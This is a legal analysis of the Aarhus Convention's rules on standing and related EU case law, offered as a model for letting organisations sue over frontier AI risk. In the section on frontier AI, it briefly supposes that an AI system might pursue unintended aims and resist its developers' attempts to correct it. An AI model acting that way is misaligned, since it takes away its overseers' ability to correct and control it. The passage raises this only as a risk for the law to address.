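# The Aarhus Convention's access to justice as a model for public-interest standing over frontier AI risk

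## Standing, diffuse risk and what the Aarhus Convention guarantees

The Aarhus Convention is an environmental treaty that governments adopted in Aarhus, Denmark, in 1998. It obliges the states that have joined it to let members of the public and environmental organisations go to court over environmental decisions and breaches of environmental law. It is relevant to other fields because courts usually hear only people with a grievance particular to them, and when a danger threatens a whole population, everyone has the same grievance. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them, raises this problem acutely.

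### Why nobody may sue over a risk to everybody

Standing is the right to have a court hear one's claim. A claimant without standing loses even where the decision she challenges is plainly illegal, because the judge never considers whether it is legal. Defenders of the rule usually argue on practical grounds that judges have limited time, and that a court that heard any citizen's complaint about any government decision would end up making political decisions.

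Coltura, in a study paper on environmental organisations' access to the courts, notes that many legal systems traditionally allow only claimants with an individual right or a private interest to sue. The stricter test, impairment of a right, requires a claimant to show that the decision breaches a rule that exists to protect her. Germany is the standard example. The looser test, sufficient interest, requires only a real stake in the outcome. If a factory wants to discharge waste into a river, a farmer who owns water rights downstream passes both tests. An angler who fishes there every weekend probably passes only the looser one. Someone at the other end of the country who thinks the river ought to be clean has traditionally passed neither.

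The classic rules on standing leave a gap in environmental law. The European Commission observed in its *Impact Assessment on a Commission Initiative on Access to Justice in Environmental Matters* (2017) that environmental law addresses society at large, including future generations, and protects biodiversity, water and soil rather than private interests. Under the classic rules, someone can sue only where a particular interest, such as property, is also at stake. Eleanor Sharpston, then an Advocate General (an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice), made the same point at a hearing when she said "the fish cannot go to Court".

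The case before her concerned a company, Trianel, that had a permit to build a coal-fired power station at Lünen in western Germany. According to InforMEA's summary of *Bund für Umwelt und Naturschutz Deutschland v. Bezirksregierung Arnsberg* (2011), the site lay within eight kilometres of five conservation areas, and the local branch of Friends of the Earth challenged the permit in court. The branch relied on nature-protection rules that served the general public rather than individuals, so under German law the permit impaired no individual's right and nobody could complain of the breach. The Court of Justice held in May 2011 that national law may not exclude environmental organisations on that ground. UK Human Rights Blog's *Don't mention the Umwelt* (2011) explained that such organisations are allowed to sue so that someone checks compliance with rules that protect the public interest.

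Risk makes the problem worse because it can be spread across many people, whereas river pollution at least affects identifiable people nearby. If a project adds a one-in-a-million chance of death for each of fifty million people, the expected toll is fifty lives. Any regulator would take that seriously, yet a single claimant can show a court only her own one-in-a-million risk. If the population doubled, the expected toll would double, but her case would be no stronger. She has no case if the test is whether a measure affects her differently from other people. EU law applies such a test, called individual concern, to most private parties who challenge EU acts directly. Labus (2026), in *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation*, describes what applicants in a climate case called a paradox, that people get less judicial protection as the damage becomes more serious and affects more of them.

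An *actio popularis*, a term from Roman law, is a claim that anyone may bring in the general interest. Allowing such claims would be the obvious way to remove the standing barrier, but neither of Europe's two main supranational court systems does so. Labus reports that the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Strasbourg Court) will not hear people who object to a national law merely because they think it violates human rights, if the law has not directly affected them. The EU Courts take the same approach.

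Public-interest standing is a middle course that lets some claimants, usually established organisations, defend a shared interest without proving harm to themselves. The choice of standing rule reflects a disagreement about what lawsuits are for. *The legal standing in environmental litigation before regional international courts in Africa and Latin America* distinguishes rights-based litigation from litigation over an objective interest. The old German approach makes sense if courts exist only to protect the claimant, but who brings the case matters much less if courts also exist to keep public bodies within the law.

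### The treaty and its three pillars

Aarhus takes the middle course. It grew out of Principle 10 of the Rio Declaration, a non-binding text from the 1992 UN conference on environment and development, which called for public access to environmental information, participation in decisions and effective access to courts. UNECE's *The Aarhus Convention* (2014), the implementation guide of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, describes what followed. Ministers endorsed guidelines at Sofia in 1995. A coalition of environmental groups then took part in ten negotiating sessions between June 1996 and March 1998. Ministers adopted the treaty on 25 June 1998, and it entered into force on 30 October 2001.

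Most environmental treaties consist of promises between states, but UNECE stresses that the parties to Aarhus owe their duties to the public. The Dutch government's Treaty Database now lists 48 parties (47 states and the EU). Belarus left in 2022, Guinea-Bissau joined in 2023, and Uzbekistan joined in 2025. Guinea-Bissau is the only party from outside Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia. The United States and China, where companies build most frontier models, are not parties.

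The treaty has what lawyers call three pillars, which are information, participation and access to justice. *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2005) lets anyone ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and the authority normally has a month to supply it. The authority can refuse for reasons including national defence, public security and commercial confidentiality, but it must interpret these grounds narrowly.

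The right to participate applies mainly to permits for listed activities, such as refineries and nuclear power stations. The authority must tell the public concerned about the proposal early, "when all options are open", give them the relevant documents free of charge, and let them comment. The public concerned are, broadly, people whom the decision affects or who have an interest in it, and qualifying environmental organisations are included automatically. The authority must then take due account of their comments and publish its decision with reasons. Article 9, the access-to-justice pillar, provides for a court or, in some cases, another body to review a refused request for information, an unlawful permit, or a breach of national environmental law more generally.

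Each pillar supports the next. Someone who does not know what a plant will emit can say little of use at the public hearing. The hearing produces a record of objections and official reasons, which a lawyer needs to show later that a decision was unlawful. Later pillars also support earlier ones, because an authority that expects no lawsuit can safely ignore the letters it gets.

The Aarhus Convention guarantees less than some of its language suggests. Article 1 refers to the right of every person, in present and future generations, to live in an environment adequate to health and well-being, but the parties undertake to guarantee only the three procedural rights. Britain said so when it ratified the treaty, and called the right to an adequate environment an aspiration. *Marking out the Interpretive Possibilities of the Aarhus Convention* (Smyth, 2022) describes a more generous reading by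 the legal scholar Emily Barritt, in which Article 1 identifies a moral right and leaves room for a legal one to emerge. Claimants today should plan around the narrow reading. They can challenge a permit because the authority skipped a required step or broke environmental law, but Aarhus alone gives them no claim against air pollution that national law allows.

The duties also weaken as decisions become more general. Parties must provide for public participation when deciding whether to permit a listed activity, but they need only "strive to promote" it when preparing government regulations that may significantly affect the environment. The definition of a public authority excludes bodies acting in a legislative capacity, which matters a good deal for AI because many of the rules on it do not yet exist.

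### Which court applies which treaty

Ordinary national courts hear most disputes about Aarhus rights. Beyond them are three international bodies that newcomers easily confuse.

| Body | What it applies | Who can go to it | Force of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg Court | The European Convention on Human Rights (the European Convention) | People and groups who claim to be victims of a violation, normally after trying the national courts | Judgment binds the state concerned |
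| EU Courts in Luxembourg (the Court of Justice and the General Court) | EU law, including Aarhus as part of it | National judges with a question of EU law; private parties directly, but on strict conditions | Binding |
| Compliance Committee | Aarhus itself | Members of the public, among others | Findings, which go to the meeting of the treaty's parties for endorsement |

The European Convention, the Aarhus Convention and the EU have overlapping but different memberships. Switzerland and Britain belong to both conventions but not to the EU. The EU is a party to Aarhus but has not joined the European Convention, so, as Labus notes, its courts may have no legal duty to copy Strasbourg's rules on who can sue.

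Ordinary people can reach the Compliance Committee more easily than the other bodies, but governments can also resist it more easily. Carol Day's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance* describes it as facilitative rather than judicial. In November 2025 the British government refused to endorse the Committee's findings on Britain's high environmental litigation costs and its failure to routinely consult the public about draft environmental legislation.

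### Frontier AI and the duty to protect life

The models that count as frontier AI change quickly, since a leading model becomes ordinary within a year. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Besides answering questions, they work as agents, carrying out long software tasks towards a goal set by someone else.

The catastrophes that people fear from frontier AI involve either misuse or loss of control. Someone might use a model to help make a biological weapon or to attack power and water systems, or a system might pursue aims that its developers never intended and resist their attempts to correct it. People disagree widely about how likely any of this is. These risks are difficult for the law of standing because more or less everyone faces them. The power station in Trianel had conservation areas within eight kilometres, but a model that anyone can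 reach over the internet has no comparable surrounding area that it particularly endangers. If the worst happened, suing afterwards might achieve nothing.

Human rights law can require a state to act against a danger that it did not create. Lawyers call this a positive obligation, meaning a duty to protect a right in addition to the duty not to violate it. The leading example for dangerous activities under the European Convention is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, which the Strasbourg Court decided in 2004. In 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, and the landslide buried the slum dwellings below, killing 39 people. An expert report had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The Court found a violation of the right to life. It held that a state must have laws and administrative arrangements that effectively deter threats to life, which for dangerous activities means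 rules on licensing, operation and supervision. The state must also take practical measures against dangers it knows or ought to know about. The Court applied these duties to any activity, public or private, that may endanger life.

Mr Öneryıldız had standing because nine of his relatives had died in the explosion at the rubbish tip. The state's duty to regulate exists before a disaster, but the claimant best placed to enforce it appears only afterwards. Enforcement after the fact is tolerable for rubbish tips, where a judgment about one explosion may prevent the next, but it would be little help against a catastrophe that happens only once. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), a case about Swiss climate policy, the Strasbourg Court opened a way for associations to sue without being victims themselves.

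### Three kinds of state failure

How far any of this helps a claimant depends on what the state has done wrong.

An *unlawful decision* is a flawed authorisation. The permit for Trianel's power station is an environmental example, if the challengers were right. For AI, suppose a statute requires a regulator to examine an independent safety evaluation before approving a model, and the regulator approves one without doing so. A court can then check the decision against the rule, which is the kind of dispute Aarhus handles best.

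In cases of *non-enforcement*, a rule exists but the authority does not enforce it. For example, a state might let groundwater deteriorate despite a duty under EU law to protect it. ClientEarth's *Court of Justice ensures standing for individuals to challenge breaches of the Water Framework Directive* reports that people with a right to use the affected groundwater can enforce that duty in national courts. The AI equivalent would be a regulator that has to police the reporting of serious incidents but does nothing when it learns that a developer has concealed one. A claimant can point to the broken rule, but the regulator will probably argue that it has discretion over which breaches to pursue, and the judge will have to decide how much of that discretion to respect.

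*Legislative inaction* means there are no adequate rules to break. A legislature sets too weak a climate target or, for AI, passes no law requiring anyone to test a dangerous model before releasing it. Litigants sometimes try to present this as an unlawful decision by suing the officials who apply the weak law. *EU's Aarhus Regulation cannot be used to challenge indirectly a level of climate ambition* (Ziegler, 2026) reports a recent attempt. Two civil society groups asked the European Commission to review its own rules on how much greenhouse gas each EU country may emit, arguing that the rules were not ambitious enough. The Commission refused, and the General Court upheld the refusal because the Commission was only implementing targets that the legislature had set.

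A group that sued an AI regulator for faithfully applying a weak statute could expect much the same answer under a right modelled on Aarhus. The positive obligation in *Öneryıldız* goes further because it includes a duty to make adequate rules. But it comes from the European Convention on Human Rights, and individuals who invoke it must still show that they are victims.

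## Who may sue in national courts, and over what

A claimant under the Aarhus Convention must fit one of the treaty's definitions, but she does not have to be a victim, as she would at the European Court of Human Rights. Article 2(4) defines "the public" as any person or company, and their associations where national law or practice allows for them. Article 2(5) defines "the public concerned", the narrower group with a right to participate in permit decisions. This group includes people whom a decision is only likely to affect, and environmental organisations count as having an interest if they meet "any requirements under national law".

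The distinction matters because Article 9(2), the treaty's strongest right to sue, covers only "the public concerned". The weaker Article 9(3) covers any members of the public who meet "the criteria, if any, laid down in" national law. Much of the litigation over standing has been about how far states can use these two limits to keep people out of court.

### Whom a decision concerns

The number of people a decision concerns depends on the activity. *Access to Justice in European Union Law* (2021), a legal guide by ClientEarth, which itself brings environmental cases, collects the Compliance Committee's findings on this. A nuclear power plant may affect more people than a tannery or a slaughterhouse, including people in neighbouring countries. In examining Britain's decision-making on the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station, the Committee found that a project can concern people because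 of what an accident would do to them, even if an accident is very unlikely. It also counted effects on quality of life and the worries of people living within range of the possible effects.

This reading removes part of the difficulty with diffuse risk, because the Committee considers how bad an accident could be as well as one person's odds of harm. But the Committee still had in mind a plant with an area around it, and someone outside that area needs some other interest in the decision. A frontier AI model has no such area, so a judge who applied the definition to it by analogy would have to decide whether it concerns everybody or nobody in particular.

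The interest does not have to be a legal one. The Committee gives the examples of birdwatchers who want nests left intact and anglers who want waters fit for fishing. Tenants also qualify, although they do not own the property. ClientEarth reports that the Committee warned against Czech courts recognising only property rights, and that it was seriously concerned that an Austrian definition of "neighbours" might exclude tenants and workers who are near a site only temporarily.

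UNECE considers it arguable that taking part in the public hearing on a permit is enough to make someone a member of the public concerned. But states may not make participation a condition for going to court. The Committee rejected that condition in findings on Bulgaria because the treaty does not impose it. States also may not discriminate by citizenship or residence, or by where an organisation has its registered seat.

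These requirements are a minimum. A state may let everyone challenge everything, and ClientEarth names Portugal and Latvia as coming close to that.

### Permits: Article 9(2)

Article 9(2) applies to the decisions, mostly permits, in which the public has a right to participate. These cover the activities listed in the treaty and unlisted activities that may have a significant effect on the environment, though each state determines which unlisted activities qualify.

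A member of the public concerned can have a court, or another independent and impartial body, review the "substantive and procedural legality" of the decision. She can therefore argue that the authority skipped the hearing or that the permit breaks environmental law. The state may require her to go through an administrative appeal first.

Under Article 9(2), each state chooses whether claimants must show a sufficient interest or the impairment of a right. It also defines those terms, but must do so consistently with the aim of "wide access to justice". A qualifying environmental organisation has standing under either test, because the treaty deems it to have both a sufficient interest and rights that a decision can impair. This is a legal fiction, since an organisation does not breathe the air or drink the water, but it gives Article 9(2) its strength. The state can regulate which organisations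 qualify, but it cannot turn away a qualifying organisation for having nothing personal at stake.

Individuals have less scope to sue, because a state with a rights test may let them rely only on rules that protect their own rights. The state may also refuse to annul a permit over a procedural error that made no difference to the outcome. ClientEarth explains that the EU's Court of Justice allows this refusal only if the national court can establish that the decision would have been the same without the error, and does not make the claimant prove otherwise. The Court ruled against Germany for putting the burden of proof on the claimant. In another German case, documents explaining a project's effects on water were missing from the public consultation. The Court treated this as an error that affected the decision, because people cannot comment usefully on effects that nobody has described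 to them.

### Other breaches of environmental law: Article 9(3)

Article 9(3) requires states to give members of the public access to procedures for challenging "acts and omissions by private persons and public authorities" that contravene national environmental law. It applies even when there is no flawed permit to challenge. If a factory with a lawful permit discharges twice what the permit allows and the inspectorate does nothing, a claimant can proceed against the factory for the discharge or against the inspectorate for its failure to act.

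Article 9(2) mainly provides a remedy for unlawful decisions, while Article 9(3) also covers failures to enforce the law. Neither can be used to challenge a legislature's failure to act, because the treaty exempts legislatures and the claimant must in any case identify a law that someone has broken.

Martins (2025), in a report for the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental citizens' organisations, calls Article 9(3) the closest the treaty comes to an environmental *actio popularis*. That fairly describes its reach, but its guarantee is much looser than the one in Article 9(2). States may set criteria for who can use it, and no clause declares that environmental organisations meet them. States may also offer an administrative procedure instead of a court. Read literally, Article 9(3) would let a government write criteria that hardly anyone could satisfy and claim to have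 complied.

The Compliance Committee does not read it that way. *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* reports that the Committee accepts that states need not let anyone challenge anything. But the Committee says they may not use the phrase about criteria as an excuse for rules so strict that they bar all or almost all environmental organisations, and that access must be the presumption, not the exception. In a Swedish example given by ClientEarth, the Committee was willing to accept a general requirement that a decision affect the claimant adversely, but it objected to making standing depend only on the claimant's distance from the site.

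A state cannot blame its judges or its constitution for narrow standing rules either. According to UNECE, Belgium pointed to its federal structure, and the Committee replied that a state's internal division of powers does not excuse breaking a treaty. The Committee also held that judicial independence does not relieve a government of its duty to legislate.

Governments find the Court of Justice much harder to resist than the Committee. The EU copied Article 9(2) almost word for word into its directive on environmental impact assessment, the study of a project's likely effects required before approval. It has never adopted a general directive to implement Article 9(3). The Court therefore had a detailed EU text to apply in disputes about major projects, but had to improvise in the rest of environmental law.

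### Sweden's 2,000-member rule

The leading case on what a state may demand of an organisation is *Djurgården-Lilla Värtans Miljöskyddsförening v Stockholms kommun genom dess marknämnd* (2009), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Stockholm wanted to replace overhead high-tension lines with cables in a tunnel about a kilometre long. Groundwater would leak into the tunnel, so the city needed consent to drain it off and to put water back into the ground. The regional authority concluded that the works were likely to have significant environmental effects. In December 2006 an environmental court, acting as the permitting authority, granted consent.

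A local environmental association appealed. Swedish law let an association appeal only if its purpose under its statutes was to protect nature and the environment, it had been active in Sweden for at least three years, and it had at least 2,000 members. The association was too small, so the appeal court declared the case inadmissible. Sweden's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether a state could let small local associations take part in the decision but deny them the right to challenge it.

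Sweden argued that small associations had ample opportunity to make their case before the decision, and that they could ask a larger association to appeal on their behalf. It acknowledged that only two associations in the country were large enough to do so.

The CJEU rejected both arguments. Taking part in a decision serves a different purpose from having a court review it afterwards, so generous rights to participate do not justify narrow access to court. A large association asked to step in might have little interest in a small local project. It would also receive many such requests and have to choose among them, and nobody could review its choices.

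The Court said that a state may require an organisation to have environmental protection as its object. A minimum membership may also be relevant, as a check that the organisation exists and is active. But the number must not be so high that it defeats the aim of making judicial review easier, and 2,000 was too high. The Court did not say what number would have been acceptable. On its reasoning, members are evidence that an organisation is genuine, and a few dozen active members might be as good evidence as several thousand names on a mailing list.

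### Germany's restriction on arguments

German law let environmental organisations sue but allowed them to raise very few arguments, as the dispute over Trianel's coal-fired power station at Lünen showed.

A 2006 German statute exempted recognised environmental associations from the usual requirement to show that a right had been impaired. But it let them rely only on environmental rules "which confer individual rights". The German court explained that a rule does this if it defines clearly enough the protected interest, how someone might impair it, and the class of people it protects. Rules about noise from neighbouring property may well meet this test, but rules that protect habitats or water in general do not.

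As a result, the German court could do nothing about a permit it considered illegal, even though the claimant had standing. According to the judgment that InforMEA reproduces, the court had concluded that the permit broke habitat law, because the impact assessment had not shown that the plant was unlikely to have a significant effect on nearby conservation areas.

The Court of Justice resolved the problem by relying on the treaty's clause, repeated in the EU directive, that deems environmental organisations to have rights capable of impairment. If those were only the rights that individuals already have, organisations could not check compliance with most environmental law. The Court therefore held that an organisation's rights must include the national rules that implement EU environmental law, as well as EU rules with direct effect, which a court can apply without further legislation. The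 state may not impose conditions that an organisation could not satisfy, such as living near the installation.

The clause also had direct effect because it was precise and unconditional. The association could rely on it against the German statute without waiting for parliament to amend the law.

The ruling still allowed Germany to limit individuals to claims based on their individual rights. It also covered only rules that flow from EU law, although the German court had asked about every environmental rule relevant to a permit, including purely national ones. The Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, summarised the ruling somewhat more broadly in its *Auswertung des EuGH-Urteils vom 12. Mai 2011 zum Klagerecht von Umweltverbänden*, as finding that restricting organisations to claims based on individual rights falls short of international as well as European requirements.

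### Slovakia's bears and Austria's snow machines

The Swedish and German cases concerned projects large enough for the directive on impact assessment to apply. Outside the directive's scope, organisations had to rely on Article 9(3), as a Slovak association tried to do in the CJEU's *Lesoochranárske zoskupenie VLK v Ministerstvo životného prostredia Slovenskej republiky* (2011).

The association had learned that hunting groups and others were seeking exemptions from nature protection rules, including those protecting the brown bear. Slovak law treated the association as a "participant", who could see the files, attend hearings and submit evidence. It asked to be a "party" because only those who had been parties could sue. The environment ministry refused, so the association went to court and argued that Article 9(3) had direct effect, meaning that a Slovak judge could apply it as it stood.

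The CJEU held that Article 9(3) did not have direct effect. Only people who meet a state's criteria have rights under it, so the provision is incomplete until the state has settled those criteria. The German case was won on a clause about organisations that a judge could apply without waiting for the state to act, and Article 9(3) contains no clause that precise.

But the brown bear is strictly protected under EU law, and national procedure may not make it practically impossible to enforce rights under EU law. The Court therefore required the Slovak court to interpret its procedural rules "to the fullest extent possible" so that the association could challenge the exemptions. Lawyers call this the duty of consistent interpretation.

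*Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* describes how Sharpston, again the Advocate General, advised the Court that it lacked jurisdiction to decide whether Article 9(3) had direct effect. The EU had passed no law to carry out Article 9(3) in the member states, and had formally declared that they were still responsible for doing so. The Court took jurisdiction anyway, reasoning that EU law covers most of the field and that one provision should not mean different things in different countries. If it had followed her advice, each country's judges would have decided what Article 9(3) meant there.

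Consistent interpretation works only where national law is open to interpretation, because a judge cannot read a clear prohibition as a permission. Austrian law came much closer to such a prohibition.

The Austrian case, the CJEU's *Protect Natur-, Arten- und Landschaftsschutz Umweltorganisation v Bezirkshauptmannschaft Gmünd* (2017), concerned a ski resort that wanted to extend the permit for its snow-making plant, which drew on a reservoir fed by a small river. Protect, a recognised environmental organisation, objected that noise from the plant had already driven several species of protected birds from the area. It later argued in court that the plant had also damaged the river. EU water law forbids states to let the condition of a body of water deteriorate.

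Only a party to the permit procedure could sue over the permit. Parties had to be the applicant or have rights at stake, such as fishing rights or rights to use the water. ClientEarth explains that Austria gave environmental organisations party status only in impact assessment procedures and some cases about industrial emissions, and the snow-making permit involved neither. The district authority turned Protect away because it had not claimed any rights under water law. The regional court then dismissed its action because it had not asserted such rights in time, although it had none to assert.

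The CJEU first pointed out that Article 9(2) might apply after all. In a 2016 judgment about an enclosure on a protected site in Slovakia, it had held that Article 9(2), the stronger provision, can cover an unlisted project if the authorities must assess whether the project is likely to have significant effects. Protect could therefore use Article 9(2) unless the Austrian judges could rule out a significant effect on the river, in which case it could rely only on Article 9(3).

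For that second possibility, the CJEU relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds member states when they implement EU law, including when they set the procedure for enforcing an EU rule on water. Article 47 of the Charter guarantees an effective remedy before a court. Article 9(3) of the Convention still had no direct effect, but read together with Article 47, it obliged Austria to let a properly constituted environmental organisation challenge the permit. States may set criteria, but not ones so strict that organisations effectively cannot sue.

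The Austrian court had to try consistent interpretation first. If that failed, it had to disapply the national rule, that is, decide the case as though the rule did not exist. This closed the gap left by the Slovak case, because even a clear national prohibition could no longer keep the organisation out of court.

Protect had also wanted to take part in the permit procedure. Article 9(3) gives no such right, and the Court treated participation and litigation as separate matters. But Austria let only parties to the procedure go to court, so it could not refuse party status to organisations entitled to sue.

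For anyone who wants to copy the model, it matters that the power to disapply national law came from the EU Charter. In *Deutsche Umwelthilfe* (2022), a case about vehicle approvals, the Court based that power on Article 47 of the Charter alone. *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* observes that the Court has consistently grounded these duties in principles of EU law and has avoided citing the Compliance Committee, even when it reached much the same conclusions. The paper suggests that the Court does this because relying openly on the treaty would put pressure on it to relax its own strict rules for challenges to EU acts.

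Of the 47 states that have joined Aarhus, 20 are outside the EU. Claimants there cannot rely on the Charter, and how much Article 9(3) helps them depends on national law and on whether their government follows the Committee's findings. Even inside the EU, the Charter argument works only for claimants enforcing an EU environmental rule. An organisation that wants to enforce a purely national rule has a weaker case.

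### How states decide which organisations qualify

Under these cases, states may screen organisations within limits, and their rules for doing so differ quite a lot. The Swedish and Slovak entries below describe the rules as they stood when the Court considered them.

| State | What an organisation had or has to show | What it gained or gains |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden (2009 case) | Environmental purpose in its statutes, three years' activity in Sweden, 2,000 members | A right to appeal against permits |
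| Slovakia (2011 case) | Legal personality, nature protection as its object for at least a year, written notice that it would take part | Information, access to files and a place at hearings, but not the status of a party |
| Germany | Official recognition, which is open to foreign organisations too | A right to sue over many decisions without an impaired right of its own |
| France | Accreditation as an environmental protection association | A presumption that it has standing |

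Recognition systems largely settle an organisation's standing before any dispute begins, but an official must first approve the organisation. Martins describes German recognition as so stringent and time-consuming that it often hinders organisations from taking part effectively in legal proceedings. Even recognised organisations cannot challenge some decisions. German law excludes noise action plans from judicial review, for example, along with certain decisions to depart from planning goals. In France, accredited associations do well, but individuals and other kinds of legal entity find it much harder to get a hearing.

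Legislatures presumably like requirements about age and size because they are easy for officials to check and hard to manipulate. But these requirements favour established causes. Requiring three years of activity is no obstacle to a conservation society that has existed for decades, but it would have excluded most organisations concerned with frontier AI until recently, and would still exclude any newly formed in response to a new danger. An organisation whose statutes are about the environment would also pass the Aarhus test of purpose, while a digital rights group or an association of computer scientists would fail it, however much it knew about the model in question.

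The overall record on Article 9(3) is poor. ClientEarth's guide finds great disparities among EU countries and considerable obstacles in the vast majority of them, citing national studies from 2012 and 2013 and a comparative study that the consultancy Milieu completed in September 2019. More recent evidence covers fewer countries. The European Environmental Bureau reviewed nearly a hundred French and German court decisions from January 2019 to December 2024. Martins reports that both countries have tried to bring their law into line with the treaty, but that obstacles remain, particularly over standing. Both organisations campaign for wider access, so they can be expected to dwell on the obstacles. Still, the number of national courts that have had to ask the EU Court of Justice to clarify the rules suggests that the problem is real.

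The table sets out the position under each provision, with Article 9(3) divided according to whether the claimant can invoke EU law.

| Provision | Who may sue | What they may challenge | Where states keep discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9(2), individuals | Members of the public concerned with a sufficient interest or an impaired right | The substance and procedure of permits and other decisions open to public participation | Choice and definition of the test, if access stays wide; whether to confine individuals to rules that protect their own rights |
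| Article 9(2), organisations | Environmental organisations that meet national requirements | The same decisions, including, in the EU, for breach of EU-derived rules that protect only the public interest | Requirements on purpose, activity and, within reason, membership |
| Article 9(3), without EU law | Members of the public who meet any national criteria | Acts and omissions of authorities and private persons that break national environmental law | The criteria, unless they bar all or almost all environmental organisations; whether to provide a court or an administrative procedure |
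| Article 9(3) with Article 47 of the EU Charter | At least, properly constituted environmental organisations | Decisions that may breach EU environmental law, such as the rule against letting waters deteriorate | Criteria that do not make it effectively impossible for organisations to sue; national courts must disapply stricter ones |

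## Challenging EU institutions, and the exclusion of legislation

The Court of Justice made Sweden, Germany and Austria open their courts to environmental organisations, but it applies much stricter rules to challenges against the EU's own institutions. To challenge something the European Commission has done, an organisation must either pass a test from a 1963 case about clementines or use an indirect procedure that the EU created to comply with Aarhus.

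### The individual-concern test

Under the EU's founding treaties, private parties can usually ask the EU Courts to annul an act addressed to somebody else only if the act is of "direct and individual concern" to them. The Court of Justice defined individual concern in *Plaumann*, where a Hamburg importer challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower its customs duty on clementines. The Court held that the refusal would individually concern the firm only if it affected the firm because of attributes peculiar to it, or circumstances that set it apart from everyone else. The firm had no standing, because anyone could start importing clementines.

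The test compares the claimant with other people and takes no account of how badly the act harms her. If an EU decision orders one named farm to stop drawing water, the farmer can sue. If an EU regulation lets the water table fall under ten thousand farms, probably none of the farmers can sue, because each is in the same position as 9,999 others. The test therefore leads to the paradox that fewer people can challenge an act when it harms more of them.

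*Carvalho* is the standard climate example. In 2018, families from several European countries, Kenya and Fiji, together with an association of young Sami from Sweden, sought deeper emissions cuts by challenging three EU laws designed to cut emissions by 40 per cent by 2030. They argued that they met the test for standing because climate change affects each person differently, with drought ruining one family's crops while another family loses its snow. The EU Courts replied that these differences do not single anyone out, since everybody is affected in some way. The General Court dismissed the case in 2019. The Court of Justice upheld the dismissal in 2021, adding that the test would mean nothing if alleging a breach of fundamental rights were enough to pass it. Neither court considered whether 40 per cent was adequate.

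Since 2009 the treaties have let claimants challenge some non-legislative rules without showing individual concern. But they must still show that the rule directly changes their own legal position, which an environmental organisation seldom can. The Court of Justice usually answers complaints about these limits by saying that people without standing in the EU courts can sue in a national court, which can then ask the Court of Justice whether the EU act is valid.

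### The finding against the EU

ClientEarth complained to the Aarhus Compliance Committee in 2008 (case ACCC/C/2008/32). In the first of two reports, in 2011, the Committee concluded that *Plaumann*, applied to environmental matters, in effect stops any member of the public from challenging an EU decision. It warned that the EU would breach the treaty if its courts continued this way, but did not yet decide whether another procedure made up for the problem.

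The EU set up a procedure called internal review in its Aarhus Regulation of 2006. It allowed organisations, but not individuals, to ask an EU body to reconsider its own act and to go to court over the reply. The act had to be "of individual scope", such as an authorisation for one company's product. This excluded rules of general application, which usually matter more to the environment. In 2017 the Committee found that internal review did not make up for the *Plaumann* test for standing, and that the EU was in breach of Article 9(3). When the treaty's parties met that year to endorse the finding, the EU objected, and the parties postponed the decision until 2021.

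The EU amended the regulation in October 2021, shortly before the parties met again. Richelle and Bertram (2026), in *Environmental Justice in Times of Emergency*, attribute the amendment to the Committee's findings. The amendment made general rules subject to internal review and allowed individuals to request review under certain conditions. It could not change the *Plaumann* test, because the test is the Court's interpretation of the founding treaties and an ordinary regulation cannot change those treaties.

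### Internal review, step by step

Internal review is attractive because the EU body must address its reply to the organisation that made the request. The organisation can then challenge the reply in court without having to prove individual concern.

An organisation may request a review if it is independent and non-profit, has environmental protection as its primary stated aim, has existed for more than two years, and works on the subject of the request. Since April 2023 individuals may also request one, through a lawyer or a qualifying organisation. They can show that the breach impairs their rights and affects them directly in a way that it does not affect the public at large, a test fairly close to *Plaumann*. Alternatively, they can show a sufficient public interest and the support of 4,000 people from at least five member states, with at least 250 from each. Unusually for a standing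 rule, this second option becomes easier to satisfy as a danger affects more people.

The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2026) in *Global Legal Action Network and CAN-Europe v Commission* (*GLAN*) sets out what organisations may challenge. An act must be non-legislative, have legal effects outside the institution, and contain provisions that may contravene environmental law. An omission qualifies if the body failed to adopt such an act when it should have. Environmental law includes any EU legislation that contributes to the aims of environmental policy, which include protecting human health, whatever the legislation's formal basis. The procedure can therefore extend to bodies that do not regulate the environment. Bechtel's *ClientEarth wins first ever NGO challenge against the European Investment Bank* describes a 2023 ruling that organisations can ask the European Investment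 Bank to review its financing decisions.

The request must reach the institution within eight weeks of the act's adoption, notification or publication, whichever comes last. It must contain facts or legal arguments substantial enough to raise "serious doubts" about the institution's assessment. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Monthly case law digest November 2025* (2025), an organisation that goes to court may rely only on grounds it raised in the request. It therefore has eight weeks to prepare nearly its whole case, including the scientific evidence.

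The institution normally has another 16 weeks to reply. When it refuses, it often says both that the request is inadmissible and that it would have failed on the merits anyway. If the court agrees that the request was inadmissible, it need not consider the merits.

The organisation can then ask the General Court to annul the reply. It may argue that the institution lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural requirement, infringed the treaties or another rule of law, or misused its powers. If it wins, the institution has to reconsider the request, but the original act stays in force in the meantime.

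### How closely the court looks

Robin Wood, a German environmental organisation, and several others used internal review to challenge the EU's taxonomy, its classification of environmentally sustainable investments. The Commission had set criteria under which forestry and burning wood for energy could qualify. The organisations complained, among other things, that a forest owner could qualify with a management plan without having to maintain the amount of carbon the forest absorbs, and that holdings under 13 hectares did not have to analyse their climate benefit. The Commission found the request admissible but rejected it on the merits.

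In *Robin Wood* (*Judgment of the General Court*, 18 March 2026), the EU General Court explains how closely judges review such cases. Where an institution has to make complex assessments, the judges look for a manifest error rather than substitute their own view, and the claimant's evidence must be strong enough to make the institution's factual assessment implausible. But they also check whether the institution's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes everything relevant, and can support the conclusion, and whether the institution examined the matter carefully and impartially.

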